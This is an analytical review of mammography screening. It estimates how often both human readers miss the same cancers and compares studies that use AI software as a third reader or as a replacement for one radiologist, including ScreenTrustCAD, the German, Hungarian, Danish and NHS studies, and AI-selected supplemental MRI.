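Both Norwegian readers flagged 2,327 of the screen-detected cancers, and only one reader flagged the other 697. Suppose that the two readers, A and B, were equally good, so that each was alone in flagging half of the 697, or 348.5. Reader A then flagged 2,675.5 cancers in total, and reader B flagged 87% of those. If B's mistakes had nothing to do with A's, B would also have flagged 87% of the cancers that A missed. B's 348.5 solo finds would be that 87%, and the remaining 13% would be the cancers that neither reader flagged:

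348.5 × 348.5 / 2,327 ≈ 52

The prediction is smaller if the cancers found by only one reader are split unevenly between the two readers. If one reader had found three-quarters of them, roughly the share that second readers found in England, the prediction would be 39.

Nobody knows how many cancers both readers overlooked, but Martiniussen and colleagues' figure of 20–25% of interval cancers visible in hindsight allows a rough estimate. That share of the 735 interval cancers that followed concordant negative readings would be 147 to 184 cancers, about three times as many as we would expect if the two readers missed cancers independently.

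This is an illustration and could be wrong in either direction. With hindsight, the experts probably saw some cancers too faint for anyone to have acted on. If only 7% of the 735 were realistically detectable, the prediction of 52 would be about right.

The 20–25% figure also refers to interval cancers in general, and dismissed cancers were probably easier to see than most. If all 117 dismissed cancers were visible, only 65 to 111 visible cancers would remain among the concordant negatives. Counting the dismissed cancers as flagged would raise the prediction from 52 to about 67, so the low end of that range would be consistent with the readers making mistakes independently.

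However, the calculation leaves out the 1,650 next-round cancers that followed concordant negatives. Many were new, or too small to see two years earlier, but if even 5% were visible, that would add more than 80 cancers that both readers missed. Gommers and colleagues' data on pairs of readers also suggest that readers tend to miss the same cancers. This is probably true, although the size of the effect is uncertain. A third person with the same training would then find fewer of the remaining cancers than if readers' misses were independent, and a reader that makes different mistakes would be more useful.

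### How missed cancers come to light

Interval cancers are diagnosed outside the screening programme, so someone has to report them to it. In the Australian state of Victoria, the law requires doctors to notify the cancer registry, which passes the cases to the screening service. In Norway, the Cancer Registry runs the screening programme itself.

Radiologists can then re-examine the earlier mammogram. They usually call a cancer missed if it was plainly visible, and a true interval cancer if there was nothing to see. Many reviews also have a category for minimal signs, which are visible in retrospect but too subtle for missing them to count as an error. Some cancers are occult, meaning they do not show even on a mammogram taken at diagnosis.

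Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989), in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, reviewed 158 interval cancers from a Dutch programme that began in 1975. They classified 26% as missed, 58% as true interval cancers and 16% as occult. The share of missed cancers did not fall as the programme gained experience. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, cite later reviews with similar results. A Welsh review of 692 interval cancers found that 17.7% had been missed, and an Italian review of 130 found that 22% had been missed.

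Missed cancers also seem to be more dangerous than true interval cancers. In the Welsh data, 55% of women with a missed cancer were alive ten years later, compared with 77.5% of those with a true interval cancer and 81.6% of those with a screen-detected one. In Italy, 25% of the missed cancers had spread extensively to the lymph nodes, compared with 10% of the true interval cancers. This is probably because the missed tumours had been growing for longer before treatment, even though true interval cancers must grow fast to appear from nothing within two or three years. The Welsh women were screened around 2000, and treatment has improved since, so the survival gap may be narrower today.

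The share of interval cancers that reviewers call missed depends on how much they know about the cases. The Italian reviewers read the interval cancers blind, mixed in with normal mammograms. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists looked at the screening images before the ones taken at diagnosis. This order reduces hindsight bias but doesn't eliminate it.

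*Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* describes a Norwegian trial in which five radiologists blindly re-read 110 negative examinations of women who later had an interval or next-round cancer. In 53 of them, none of the five saw anything suspicious. The radiologists then discussed the other 57 with the later images in front of them before deciding which cancers had been missed. A flag from one radiologist was enough to bring a case to this discussion, and some flags may have been in the wrong place, so the radiologists had noticed at most 57 of the cancers in the blind reading.

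A reader can miss a cancer by failing to notice it, or by noticing it and judging it harmless. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* calls these misperception and misinterpretation. If a reader flags a cancer and it is later dismissed, the error is always a misinterpretation. When both readers score the mammogram negative, the records cannot show which error occurred, because a reader who sees a shadow and judges it harmless enters the same score as one who never saw it. A mark on the image can help a reader who would otherwise overlook a cancer, but a reader who misjudges one needs to learn what such findings turn out to be. This is one reason European guidelines and the Norwegian quality manual recommend regular reviews.

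Such reviews take a lot of work. For the nationwide review described in *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer*, the Cancer Registry of Norway aimed to collect 75 screen-detected and 75 interval cancers from each of 16 centres, or 2,400 in all. The reviewing alone lasted from September 2016 to April 2017.

Counts and reviews of interval cancers also come late. A Norwegian woman screened in December 2026 can have an interval cancer until December 2028, so the registry can't finish counting, and radiologists can't start reviewing, until then. In England the wait is a year longer. Martiniussen and colleagues published their results for women screened up to 2017 in 2022.

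Small numbers add to the delay. At the rates in the Norwegian cohort, a centre that screens 10,000 women a year would have about 15 interval cancers after concordant negatives, of which three or four might be visible in hindsight. Chance will often move the total of 15 by four in either direction. If the readers at one centre became noticeably worse, it could take several years of data to detect the change.

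Re-reading a random sample of the mammograms that both readers called normal would be quicker but very inefficient. On the same figures, a radiologist would have to re-read 2,400 to 3,000 of them to find one visible cancer that was later diagnosed between screenings. If cancers found at the next screening round are included, and the same proportion of those were visible, the radiologist would still have to re-read 730 to 920 mammograms per cancer. A programme needs some way of choosing which mammograms to re-read for a second look to be worthwhile.

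### AI as an extra reader

An AI reader can make that choice. The Australian study *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* tested this on women who were first screened in 2017. The software, Transpara, scores each mammogram from 1 to 10, and about one in ten gets a 10. Twelve of the women had invasive interval cancers. Three experienced radiologists, who at first did not know the AI scores, classified five of these cancers as missed, four as having minimal signs and three as true interval cancers. Transpara gave a 10 to all five missed cancers and to two of the four with minimal signs.

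Transpara had also given a score of 10 to the mammograms of 526 other women whom the programme had not recalled. Someone would have had to review about 76 mammograms for each of the seven cancers, and then recognise the cancer. That would still be far more efficient than reviewing a random sample, though the estimate is based on very few cases.

A larger American study used tomosynthesis. *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that Manisha Bahl and colleagues ran AI software on the earlier examinations of 224 women with interval cancers. The software marked the correct location in 73 (33%). The researchers did not count marks elsewhere in the breast, because a high score for a harmless shadow would not lead a radiologist to the tumour. The software also flagged about 14% of women with normal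 results, too many to recall without a radiologist checking the images first.

These studies used old images, so they cannot show what radiologists would do with the AI's flags. Two European screening services have tried AI in practice, as a third reader alongside the two human readers.

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes the introduction of an AI product called Mia at four screening sites in Hungary. Mammograms first went through the usual double reading and arbitration. If the woman was not recalled but Mia flagged her mammogram, another experienced radiologist reviewed it with the suspicious areas marked and decided whether to recall her.

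The service began with a pilot at one site, where 396 extra reviews led to six recalls, and all six women had cancer. It then extended the pilot to all four sites, with three radiologists reviewing every mammogram the AI flagged. The AI flagged 11% of mammograms in this phase, more than the radiologists had time to review, so the service chose a stricter operating point before introducing the system into routine care in July 2022. In the first seven months of routine use, one radiologist reviewed each flagged case. The AI flagged 1,186 of 15,953 mammograms (7.4%), and the radiologists recalled 48 of these women and found 11 cancers.

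An even stricter operating point might have been better. In a simulation on the same data, the AI would have flagged only 457 mammograms and still led to ten of the 11 cancers, reducing the number of reviews per extra cancer from 108 to 46. A programme would need to confirm this on new mammograms, since a cut-off that does well on one set of 11 cancers may do less well on another.

In the pilots, women received a normal result before the extra review took place, so those who then needed a recall had already been given the all-clear. In routine use, the service waited for the review before giving women their results.

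*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of Transpara at six sites of a German screening unit. A mammogram went to the consensus conference if either radiologist flagged it or the AI gave it a score of 10. The radiologists could not see the AI's results until the conference. The programme found 115 cancers in 15,356 women. The AI alone had flagged ten of them, and it had missed 13 that the radiologists found. Conference cases rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls from 689 to 838.

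The table compares the two services. The Hungarian figures combine the extended pilot, which includes the first one, with routine use.

| What the AI added | Hungary | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reviews per 10,000 women | 882 | 561 |
| Extra recalls per 10,000 women | 28 | 97 |
| Extra cancers per 10,000 women | 10 | 7 |
| Extra reviews per extra cancer | 92 | 86 |
| Extra recalls per extra cancer | 3 | 15 |

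The extra reviewing per cancer was almost the same in both countries, but a third of the extra recalls in Hungary found a cancer, compared with 7% in Germany. The German yield is close to the Norwegian yield when only one human reader had flagged the mammogram. The Hungarian radiologists recalled 3% of the women whom the AI had flagged, while the German conference recalled about 17% of its additional cases. Cancer was also about twice as common among the Hungarian women, perhaps partly because screening had only recently resumed after an interruption. Some of the Hungarian study's authors work for Kheiron, which makes Mia, so an independent repeat would be welcome.

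The German study shows why AI might find cancers that two people have missed. Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI flagged were invasive, and four of those were lobular, a type that often distorts the surrounding tissue without forming a clear lump. Across the study, the AI flagged 13 of 14 purely lobular cancers, while the average radiologist flagged seven. But the AI missed 13 cancers, including four of the 12 that were triple-negative, an aggressive type that does not respond to hormone treatment. Lehnen and colleagues rightly counted another case as a miss because the AI's score of 10 came from a finding in the right breast, while the cancer was in the left.

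The same data allow another check on whether readers' mistakes are independent. The average German radiologist flagged 76.5% of the 115 cancers. If two such readers made independent mistakes, both would have missed about six of the cancers. In the actual pairs, both readers missed ten. The difference could be due to chance, but it is probably an underestimate, because the 115 exclude any cancer that both radiologists and the AI missed.

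All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type. Some might never have caused symptoms, so the concern about overdiagnosis with a second human reader applies here too. Evidence of fewer interval cancers would help to settle this, but Lehnen and colleagues did not follow the women for long enough, and Ng and colleagues published less than ten months after the last mammogram in their study. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports fewer interval cancers with AI in the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial, but that trial used AI in a different way.

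An extra AI reader doesn't relieve a shortage of radiologists, because it removes no human readings and adds reviews. Ng and colleagues put the increase in total reading work at 4–6%, and the German conference had 61% more cases to discuss. Finding 7–10% more cancers may justify the extra work.

### MRI after a normal mammogram

No further reading can find a tumour that does not show on the mammogram. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses a magnetic field and an injected contrast agent, can find many of these tumours, but it costs too much, and there are too few trained staff, to offer it to everyone. The ScreenTrustMRI trial in Stockholm used AI to select women with normal mammograms for MRI.

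*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes AISmartDensity, software that combines a woman's underlying risk of breast cancer, the chance that her breast tissue would hide a tumour, and any suspicious signs in the images. A high score therefore does not mean that the readers overlooked something, since the tissue may be hard to see through.

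The final results appeared in the *Lancet* on 30 November 2026. According to *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026), the software scored 59,810 women with normal results and classified 4,555 (7.6%) as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 took part in the randomised trial, in which half were offered an MRI and the rest had only ordinary screening.

The researchers followed them for 27 months and counted delayed detections, meaning interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that there were 26.1 delayed detections per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. Most of the difference came from interval cancers. At these rates, one delayed detection was avoided for every 47 women offered an MRI.

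The effect is large but based on few cases, roughly 17 delayed detections in one group and three in the other. The count also seems to omit the cancers that MRI found. In the interim results, three of those had already spread to the lymph nodes and about a quarter measured 17 mm or more, so including them would probably have raised the MRI group's rate well above 4.8. If the count does omit them, the comparison slightly favours MRI, because a large tumour would count as a delay if the next mammogram found it but not if MRI did.

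In the interim results, 559 of the 663 women assigned to MRI had the scan. Radiologists saw something that needed further investigation in 95 of them (17%), 71 had a biopsy, and 36 had cancer. That is 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 16.5 in DENSE, a Dutch trial that chose women for MRI because they had extremely dense breasts. But although MRI found 36 cancers, it lowered the number of delayed detections by only about 14. The next mammogram would have caught some of the others while they were still small, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up is needed to learn whether fewer women die.

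Several obstacles to routine use remain. AISmartDensity is a research tool not approved for clinical use, its developers ran the trial, and nobody has yet worked out whether the approach is cost-effective. Only 34% of the women invited agreed to take part. Salim and colleagues planned to have radiologists re-examine the mammograms of high-scoring women, which would show how many of the cancers a cheaper second look could have found.

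Even if a programme gave every high-risk woman an MRI, many cancers would still be detected late. Women whom the AI classified as low-risk had just under three delayed detections per 1,000. If that group includes everyone outside the top 7.6%, its 55,255 women would have about 160 delayed detections. The 4,555 high-risk women would have about 120 if none of them had an MRI.

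## Replacing one of the two readers with AI

Adding AI as a third reader gives the two radiologists more to review. To reduce their workload, the AI has to replace one of them, so that one radiologist and the AI each read every mammogram and disagreements go to arbitration.

### From images to a verdict

Today's AI readers are neural networks, software that learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Developers feed the network mammograms with known outcomes and adjust it until it gives higher scores to those with cancer. According to Lehnen and colleagues, the training set for Transpara had more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 biopsy-proven cancers.

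Insight MMG, made by the South Korean company Lunit, gives each of the four images a score for how abnormal it looks and outlines any suspicious areas. The highest of the four scores becomes the score for the whole examination, so a single suspicious area is enough for a high score. The scale runs to 100, but a score is not a percentage chance of cancer. In the Stockholm trial described below, only 8% of the women the software flagged for scoring above 53.4 turned out to have cancer.

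That cut-off of 53.4 was the trial's operating point. A lower one would have caught more cancers and raised more false alarms, as happens with a radiologist who flags more examinations. To choose an operating point, researchers usually run the software on past examinations with known outcomes, work out how each cut-off would have performed, and pick the one that suits their goal. In Stockholm, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues used 6,625 examinations from 2012 to 2015 and picked the score at which the AI and one radiologist would have found 2% more cancers than two radiologists (*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, 2023).

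Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) applied a slightly newer version of Insight MMG to Danish mammograms in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*. They chose a cut-off of 81 so that the AI would raise false alarms as often as the average first reader. The change of version may explain part of the gap between 53 and 81, but a programme can't expect the same results from another programme's cut-off.

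Some ways of choosing the cut-off also overstate the software's accuracy. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine studies that reported an AI reader's sensitivity and specificity. Three set the cut-off so that the AI's specificity matched that of human readers, and four used a cut-off recommended by the vendor or built into the model. The other two picked the cut-off that gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity on the same mammograms they then used to test the software. This makes both figures look better than they would on new mammograms.

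Even a carefully chosen cut-off for an AI reader can go out of date. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's AI reader silently at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, using a cut-off based on images from about 2016. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers chose a stricter cut-off, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

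Once the AI has an operating point, the programme applies its usual disagreement rule when the AI and the radiologist differ. The arbitrators can look at the AI's score and outlines, but they can't ask it to explain them. In programmes that recall a woman directly when both readers flag her, someone should also check the outlines to confirm that the AI and the radiologist flagged the same spot.

A programme also needs a second human reader for the women whose images the software can't handle. The Stockholm trial left out 2,763 of 58,344 women (4.7%) because they had breast implants, and nobody had validated Insight MMG on women with implants. Google's system also excludes examinations with missing or additional views.

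### An earlier attempt with computer-aided detection

The idea of replacing a reader with software is older than neural networks of this kind. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which came into use around 2000, marked suspicious areas, and a single radiologist reviewed the marks and made the decision. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) gives an average of two false marks per examination and 400 false marks for every true one.

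The main test was CADET II, a British trial that ran from 2006 to 2007 and used scanned film. The researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28, and 28,204 women had both. Among these women, double reading found 199 cancers (7.06 per 1,000) and single reading with CAD found 198 (7.02 per 1,000). Only 170 cancers were found by both methods, so each method found almost 30 that the other missed.

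CAD produced more false alarms than double reading, with a recall rate of 3.9% compared with 3.4%, or 50 more recalls per 10,000 women. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, estimated that CAD saved £1,176 of reading time per 1,000 women, but that the extra recalls cost about £764 in larger screening units. With equipment, maintenance and training included, they estimated that CAD cost £227 to £590 more than the second reader it replaced, depending on the size of the unit. They did not include the cost of arbitration, which varies between centres. British screening did not adopt CAD for single reading.

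### ScreenTrustCAD

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial by Dembrower and colleagues, is the most direct test of replacing a radiologist with an AI reader. It ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022 and included 55,581 women aged 40 to 74. Two radiologists and an AI system, Insight MMG, read each mammogram, and neither radiologist could see the other's assessment or the AI's. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it at a consensus meeting and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI's score and outlines during the meeting. The hospital's 11 breast radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience.

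The two radiologists and the AI each assessed every woman, so the researchers could calculate the outcome for any combination of readers. For one radiologist plus AI, they kept the flags raised by the first radiologist or the AI and ignored any that only the second radiologist had raised. A cancer counted as found if the woman was recalled after the arbitration meeting and a biopsy confirmed the cancer within three months of the mammogram, so these results reflect the whole process, including arbitration.

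| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 (7.4%) | 1,629 (2.9%) | 250 | 15% |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 (8.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 261 | 17% |
| AI alone | 3,162 (5.7%) | 861 (1.5%) | 246 | 29% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 (10.8%) | 1,716 (3.1%) | 269 | 16% |

Replacing the second radiologist with the AI increased the number of flagged women by 21% and the number of cancers found by 4%, but reduced recalls by 4%. The 11 extra cancers are the difference between the 19 that only the AI flagged and the eight that only the second radiologist flagged.

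The 95% confidence interval for the change in detection runs from no difference to 9% more cancers. That is well above the trial's formal target, which was only to show that the AI combination did not find over 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists. The researchers chose that margin because the least sensitive quarter of radiologists in an earlier study had been 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. In Stockholm, a 15% loss would have been about seven cancers per 10,000 women, nearly as many as the second reader adds in England, so a result close to the margin would have been a weak argument for using AI.

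Only five of the net 11 extra cancers were recorded as invasive, and four were larger than 2 cm or had spread to the lymph nodes. These numbers are too small to show whether AI shifts detection towards harmless tumours or dangerous ones.

The fall in recalls is more surprising, since the AI flagged many more cases than the radiologist it replaced. Recalls fell because nearly all the cases that only the AI had flagged were dismissed at the consensus meetings. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports that women recalled after an AI flag were more likely to have cancer than women recalled after a radiologist's flag.

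This is also the weakest point of the comparison, because when only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the people at the meeting knew that two colleagues had already found nothing in it. If the AI had replaced one of the readers, only one colleague would have looked, and the meeting would have had less reason to dismiss the case. Dembrower and colleagues point out that this probably made the AI look worse at finding cancer than it is. By the same reasoning, it probably made the recall rate look lower than it would be in such a programme.

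The problem is greater for AI alone, which found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls. These figures depend on two radiologists discussing every case the AI flagged, and in the trial they knew whether a colleague had flagged it too. If no radiologist read the mammograms first, those discussing the 3,162 flagged cases would not have that information, and might well recall more women. AI alone also found slightly fewer invasive cancers than two radiologists (187 versus 195), although this could be due to chance. Doctors would never see about 94% of the mammograms. Dembrower and colleagues say that before anyone considers using AI alone, the process would have to take account of earlier mammograms and clinical information such as current symptoms.

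Using all three readers found the most cancers, as in the German and Hungarian services. Compared with two radiologists, this approach required 100 extra discussions and between four and five extra recalls for each additional cancer found.

The trial covers one hospital, one make of X-ray machine and one AI product. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs, and one of the researchers had received speaker fees from the company. The operating point also behaved differently from what the old examinations had predicted, with a 4% gain in detection instead of the intended 2%. (The article's discussion gives the gain as 6% at one point, but its own counts give 4%.)

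### Why the trial cannot compare interval cancers

A higher detection rate is most valuable if fewer cancers surface between screenings (interval cancers). ScreenTrustCAD cannot show whether this happens, because the trial diagnosed cancers that either reading method alone would have missed. In eight women, only the second radiologist flagged the cancer. In a programme with one radiologist and AI, each would have received an all-clear and might have found a lump a year later. The trial recalled and diagnosed them, so those interval cancers could not occur. The same applies to the 19 women whose cancer only the AI flagged and who would have received an all-clear after ordinary double reading.

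The trial's interval cancers were in women whom all three readers had passed, or whom the meeting or the later tests had cleared. Every combination of readers would have missed these cancers, so counting them adds the same number to each row of the table. To compare interval cancers, researchers have to assign different women to different ways of reading, as Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) did for the MASAI trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

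Following the Stockholm women would still be useful for estimating each combination's sensitivity and for counting the interval cancers that a reader had flagged but the meeting dismissed. Dembrower and colleagues planned such a study with 23 months of follow-up, but it does not appear to have been published yet.

### After the trial

In mid-2023 the hospital permanently replaced one of its two readers with Insight MMG. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports results that Lunit announced and Dembrower presented at a radiology conference. Between nine months of screening before the pandemic, from July 2018, and nine months with AI, from July 2023, detection rose from 4.8 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate fell from 2.8% to 2.5%.

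These figures partly ease the worry about recalls, because the recall rate did not rise even though the meetings now had only one human reader's opinion to weigh against an AI flag. But the two periods are five years apart, and the readers, the women attending and the underlying rate of cancer may all have changed. The 15% rise in detection is also much larger than the 4% rise in the trial, which suggests that something besides the AI contributed. The announcement gives no figures for interval cancers.

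Lehnen and colleagues also calculated the results for their German service if Transpara had replaced one of the two radiologists instead of joining them. One radiologist and AI would have found about 110 cancers in 15,356 women, compared with 105 for two radiologists. They would have detected ten cancers that the two radiologists missed, but not four or five that the two radiologists found, much as in Stockholm. Recalls would have risen slightly, from 689 to 704, and cases sent to conference by about a third, from 1,403 to 1,848.

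The difference in cancers could easily be due to chance. As in Stockholm, two radiologists had actually read every mammogram, and the people at the conference could see the AI's results. The calculation also relies on an average of the ten radiologists, because the pair varied from woman to woman. The study is a useful check on ScreenTrustCAD from another country and with another AI product, but it has many of the same weaknesses.

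### Replaying old mammograms

Retrospective studies can cover far more women. Researchers run the AI on stored mammograms and replace one of the original readers' verdicts with the AI's. Sometimes the AI's verdict differs from the remaining reader's on a mammogram where the two original readers agreed. That case never went to arbitration, so nobody knows what the arbitrators would have decided. Researchers have to either assume a decision or measure performance before arbitration, and the study's result can depend on which they choose.

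Elhakim and colleagues used 249,402 mammograms taken in the Region of Southern Denmark between 2014 and 2018, and counted cancers diagnosed up to the next screening or within 24 months. Where a real arbitration decision was missing, they simulated one, with the same accuracy as the real arbitrators had shown in their own cases. They therefore measured detection after real or simulated arbitration.

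Standard double reading found 6.03 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. With the AI in place of the first reader, it found 6.09, and sensitivity, specificity and recalls did not change significantly. With the AI in place of the second reader, it found 5.91, which is about 30 fewer cancers out of roughly 1,500, or about one fewer per 10,000 women. Sensitivity fell by 1.6 percentage points in that arrangement, and recalls fell by 2.2%.

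The second readers in this region were more experienced and more accurate than the first readers, so replacing a second reader removed the better reader of the pair. Second readers in the large English studies also flagged more of the cancers than first readers did. A programme that replaces a reader should therefore keep its stronger readers, whether they read first or second. Most of the other studies that Elhakim and colleagues discuss did not examine which reader the AI was replacing.

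The simulated arbitrator could be wrong in either direction. If two radiologists have passed a mammogram and only the AI has flagged it, any cancer is probably fainter than those in ordinary disagreements. Real arbitrators would dismiss more of these cancers than the simulated one, so the simulation would overstate the AI's performance. It would understate that performance when the AI alone passes a cancer, because cancers flagged by two radiologists are probably easy to see and real arbitrators would dismiss fewer of them. Elhakim and colleagues also set the AI's operating point using the same mammograms they tested it on, which favours the AI. These assumptions could easily produce a difference of one cancer per 10,000 women.

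### The NHS and Dutch studies

Kelly and colleagues instead ended their analysis before arbitration. In their study, Google staff tested the company's own system on mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. A reader got credit for flagging any woman diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, including at the next screening three years later. Of the 2,001 cancers, 876 were screen-detected, 336 were interval cancers and 789 were next-round cancers.

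On this strict definition, the AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers and the first reader 43.7%. The percentages are low because cancers found in the next screening round count too. The AI also raised more false alarms. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the first reader, so it flagged about 90 more of every 10,000 healthy women.

The results differed sharply between new and returning women. Among women at their first screening, the AI flagged 7.1% and the first reader 11.8%, yet the AI flagged slightly more cancers. Radiologists are at a disadvantage without earlier images, but Google's system is not, because it uses only the four current images. Among returning women, the AI flagged the most cancers but also the most women overall. A programme could set different operating points for the two groups, though the effect would need testing.

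When the researchers replaced the second reader with AI, the number of women with cancer flagged by at least one reader rose from 8.5–8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000. The radiologist and the AI flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the human readers had flagged. Most of the cancers in both groups were invasive or high-grade (93% of the 231 and 88% of the 40).

To find each of the 231 flagged cancers, arbitrators would have to recall a woman whose mammogram two human readers had originally passed as normal, and they would have to look in the right place. The AI flagged 25% of all interval cancers, but among the flagged cancers whose location was recorded, it marked the exact spot in only 58%. It therefore correctly located about one interval cancer in seven. Its flags for the others might still have led to a recall, but the radiologists would have been examining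 something other than the tumour.

A Dutch study published in 2025 probably counts in a similar way. Hall (2025), in *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection*, describes it as a retrospective comparison that used Transpara software and mammograms from more than 42,000 women. AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one reader plus AI had 8.4% higher sensitivity. The combination flagged 282 of the 291 screen-detected cancers, along with 29 interval cancers and 38 found later.

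The women with those 349 cancers made up 5% of those the combination "recalled", which implies about 7,000 recalls, or one woman in six. Dutch radiologists judge only about 2% of examinations abnormal, so the "recalls" must be all the examinations that either reader flagged, without arbitration. With arbitration, the combination would keep this sensitivity only if arbitrators never dismissed a cancer.

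The study offers some evidence against overdiagnosis. Two-thirds of the screen-detected cancers were invasive. The share was about 27 percentage points higher among the interval and later cancers that the AI flagged and the radiologists missed, and more of these tumours were over 20 mm at diagnosis. Some of that difference is inevitable, because these cancers had longer to grow and spread into the surrounding tissue. But the interval cancers among them were clearly not overdiagnosed.

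### Pooled results

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with about a million examinations. In the six studies where the AI acted as an independent reader, it found 2% fewer cancers than standard reading (confidence interval 8% fewer to 5% more). Recalls were 12% higher (interval 10% lower to 39% higher), and almost all the variation in recalls came from real differences between the studies rather than chance.

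One of those differences is whether disagreements went to arbitration. In a German study by Heywang-Köbrunner and colleagues, a flag from either the AI or the radiologist counted as a recall, and recalls rose by 90%. Arbitration would have removed many of those recalls, so 90% is an upper limit. An average of this rise and the 4% fall in ScreenTrustCAD would not describe the result of either study.

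Two of the largest studies, by Sharma and colleagues (275,900 examinations) and Marinovich and colleagues (108,970), had a different problem. They replaced the second reader with AI, and where a new disagreement had no arbitration decision on record, they used the original second reader's verdict to settle it. If both radiologists had passed a cancer and the AI flagged it, the second reader's verdict of normal would stand and the cancer would still count as missed. Under this rule, the AI can add a cancer only if one radiologist had flagged it and arbitration had wrongly dismissed it, but it can lose any cancer that only the second reader had flagged. As expected under this rule, the two studies found 4% and 9% fewer cancers with AI.

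The table sets the method of counting beside the result for each study.

| Study | Cancers found with AI in place of one reader | When the cancer counts | Who settles new disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 4% more | After arbitration | A real consensus meeting |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 5% more | After arbitration | A real consensus conference |
| Elhakim and colleagues, first reader replaced | 1% more | After arbitration | A simulated arbitrator |
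| Elhakim and colleagues, second reader replaced | 2% fewer | After arbitration | A simulated arbitrator |
| Sharma and colleagues | 4% fewer | After arbitration | The original second reader's verdict |
| Marinovich and colleagues | 9% fewer | After arbitration | The original second reader's verdict |
| Kelly and colleagues | 18–20% more | Before arbitration | Nobody |

The large gain comes from the study that stops before arbitration, and the largest losses come from the studies in which the replaced reader's decision is still final. The software, countries and operating points also differ, so the method of counting can't explain all the variation. But the estimates based on arbitrators' real decisions are close together, at 4% and 5% more cancers, and they deserve more weight than an average of all seven.

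Sossavi and colleagues' tables also need checking against the original studies. They list ScreenTrustCAD as having no consensus or arbitration, but the trial sent every flagged case to a consensus meeting. Elsewhere they give a 21% fall in its arbitration cases, but the number of flagged cases rose by 21%.

Ciurescu and colleagues pooled only prospective trials and found that screening with AI detected 13% more cancers, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. They advise against using the figure. It combines ScreenTrustCAD, MASAI and a Korean trial in which a single radiologist read with the AI's help. Each trial used AI differently, so their average does not predict the result in a programme that used it in any one of those ways.

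They also pooled 14 studies of how well AI separates mammograms with cancer from those without. The average area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to one without, was 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. But the studies varied so much that the expected range for a new programme was 0.73 to 0.96. At the bottom of that range, the AI would be clearly worse than an average radiologist. A programme can find out where in the range it falls only by testing the software on its own mammograms.

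## What arbitrators do with cases flagged by AI

In ordinary double reading, a human reader has flagged every case that goes to arbitration. The arbitrators often know that colleague's habits and can sometimes ask what the colleague saw. When an AI replaces one of the two readers, many cases arrive with only an outline the AI drew on the image, and the one person who has read the mammogram has called it normal. The arbitrators then have to decide whether to believe the AI. If they dismiss a cancer that only the AI flagged, the woman doesn't benefit from the AI having found it.

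Researchers who simulate AI as a second reader have to guess what arbitrators would have decided in many cases that never went to arbitration. In Sharma and colleagues' *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, replacing the second reader with AI raised the simulated arbitration rate from 3.3% to 12.3%, or about nine more women in every 100. Old records are a poor guide to what arbitrators would have decided for these women, because the arbitrators in them never saw an AI flag.

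In *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2024), Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell studied how accurate arbitrators would have to be, using 108,970 examinations from Western Australia. In 20,120 of these (18%), the AI and the remaining radiologist disagreed and no real arbitration decision existed. In 1,000 simulations, they randomly assigned recalls to these cases, varying the chance of recall separately for screen-detected cancers, interval cancers and women without cancer.

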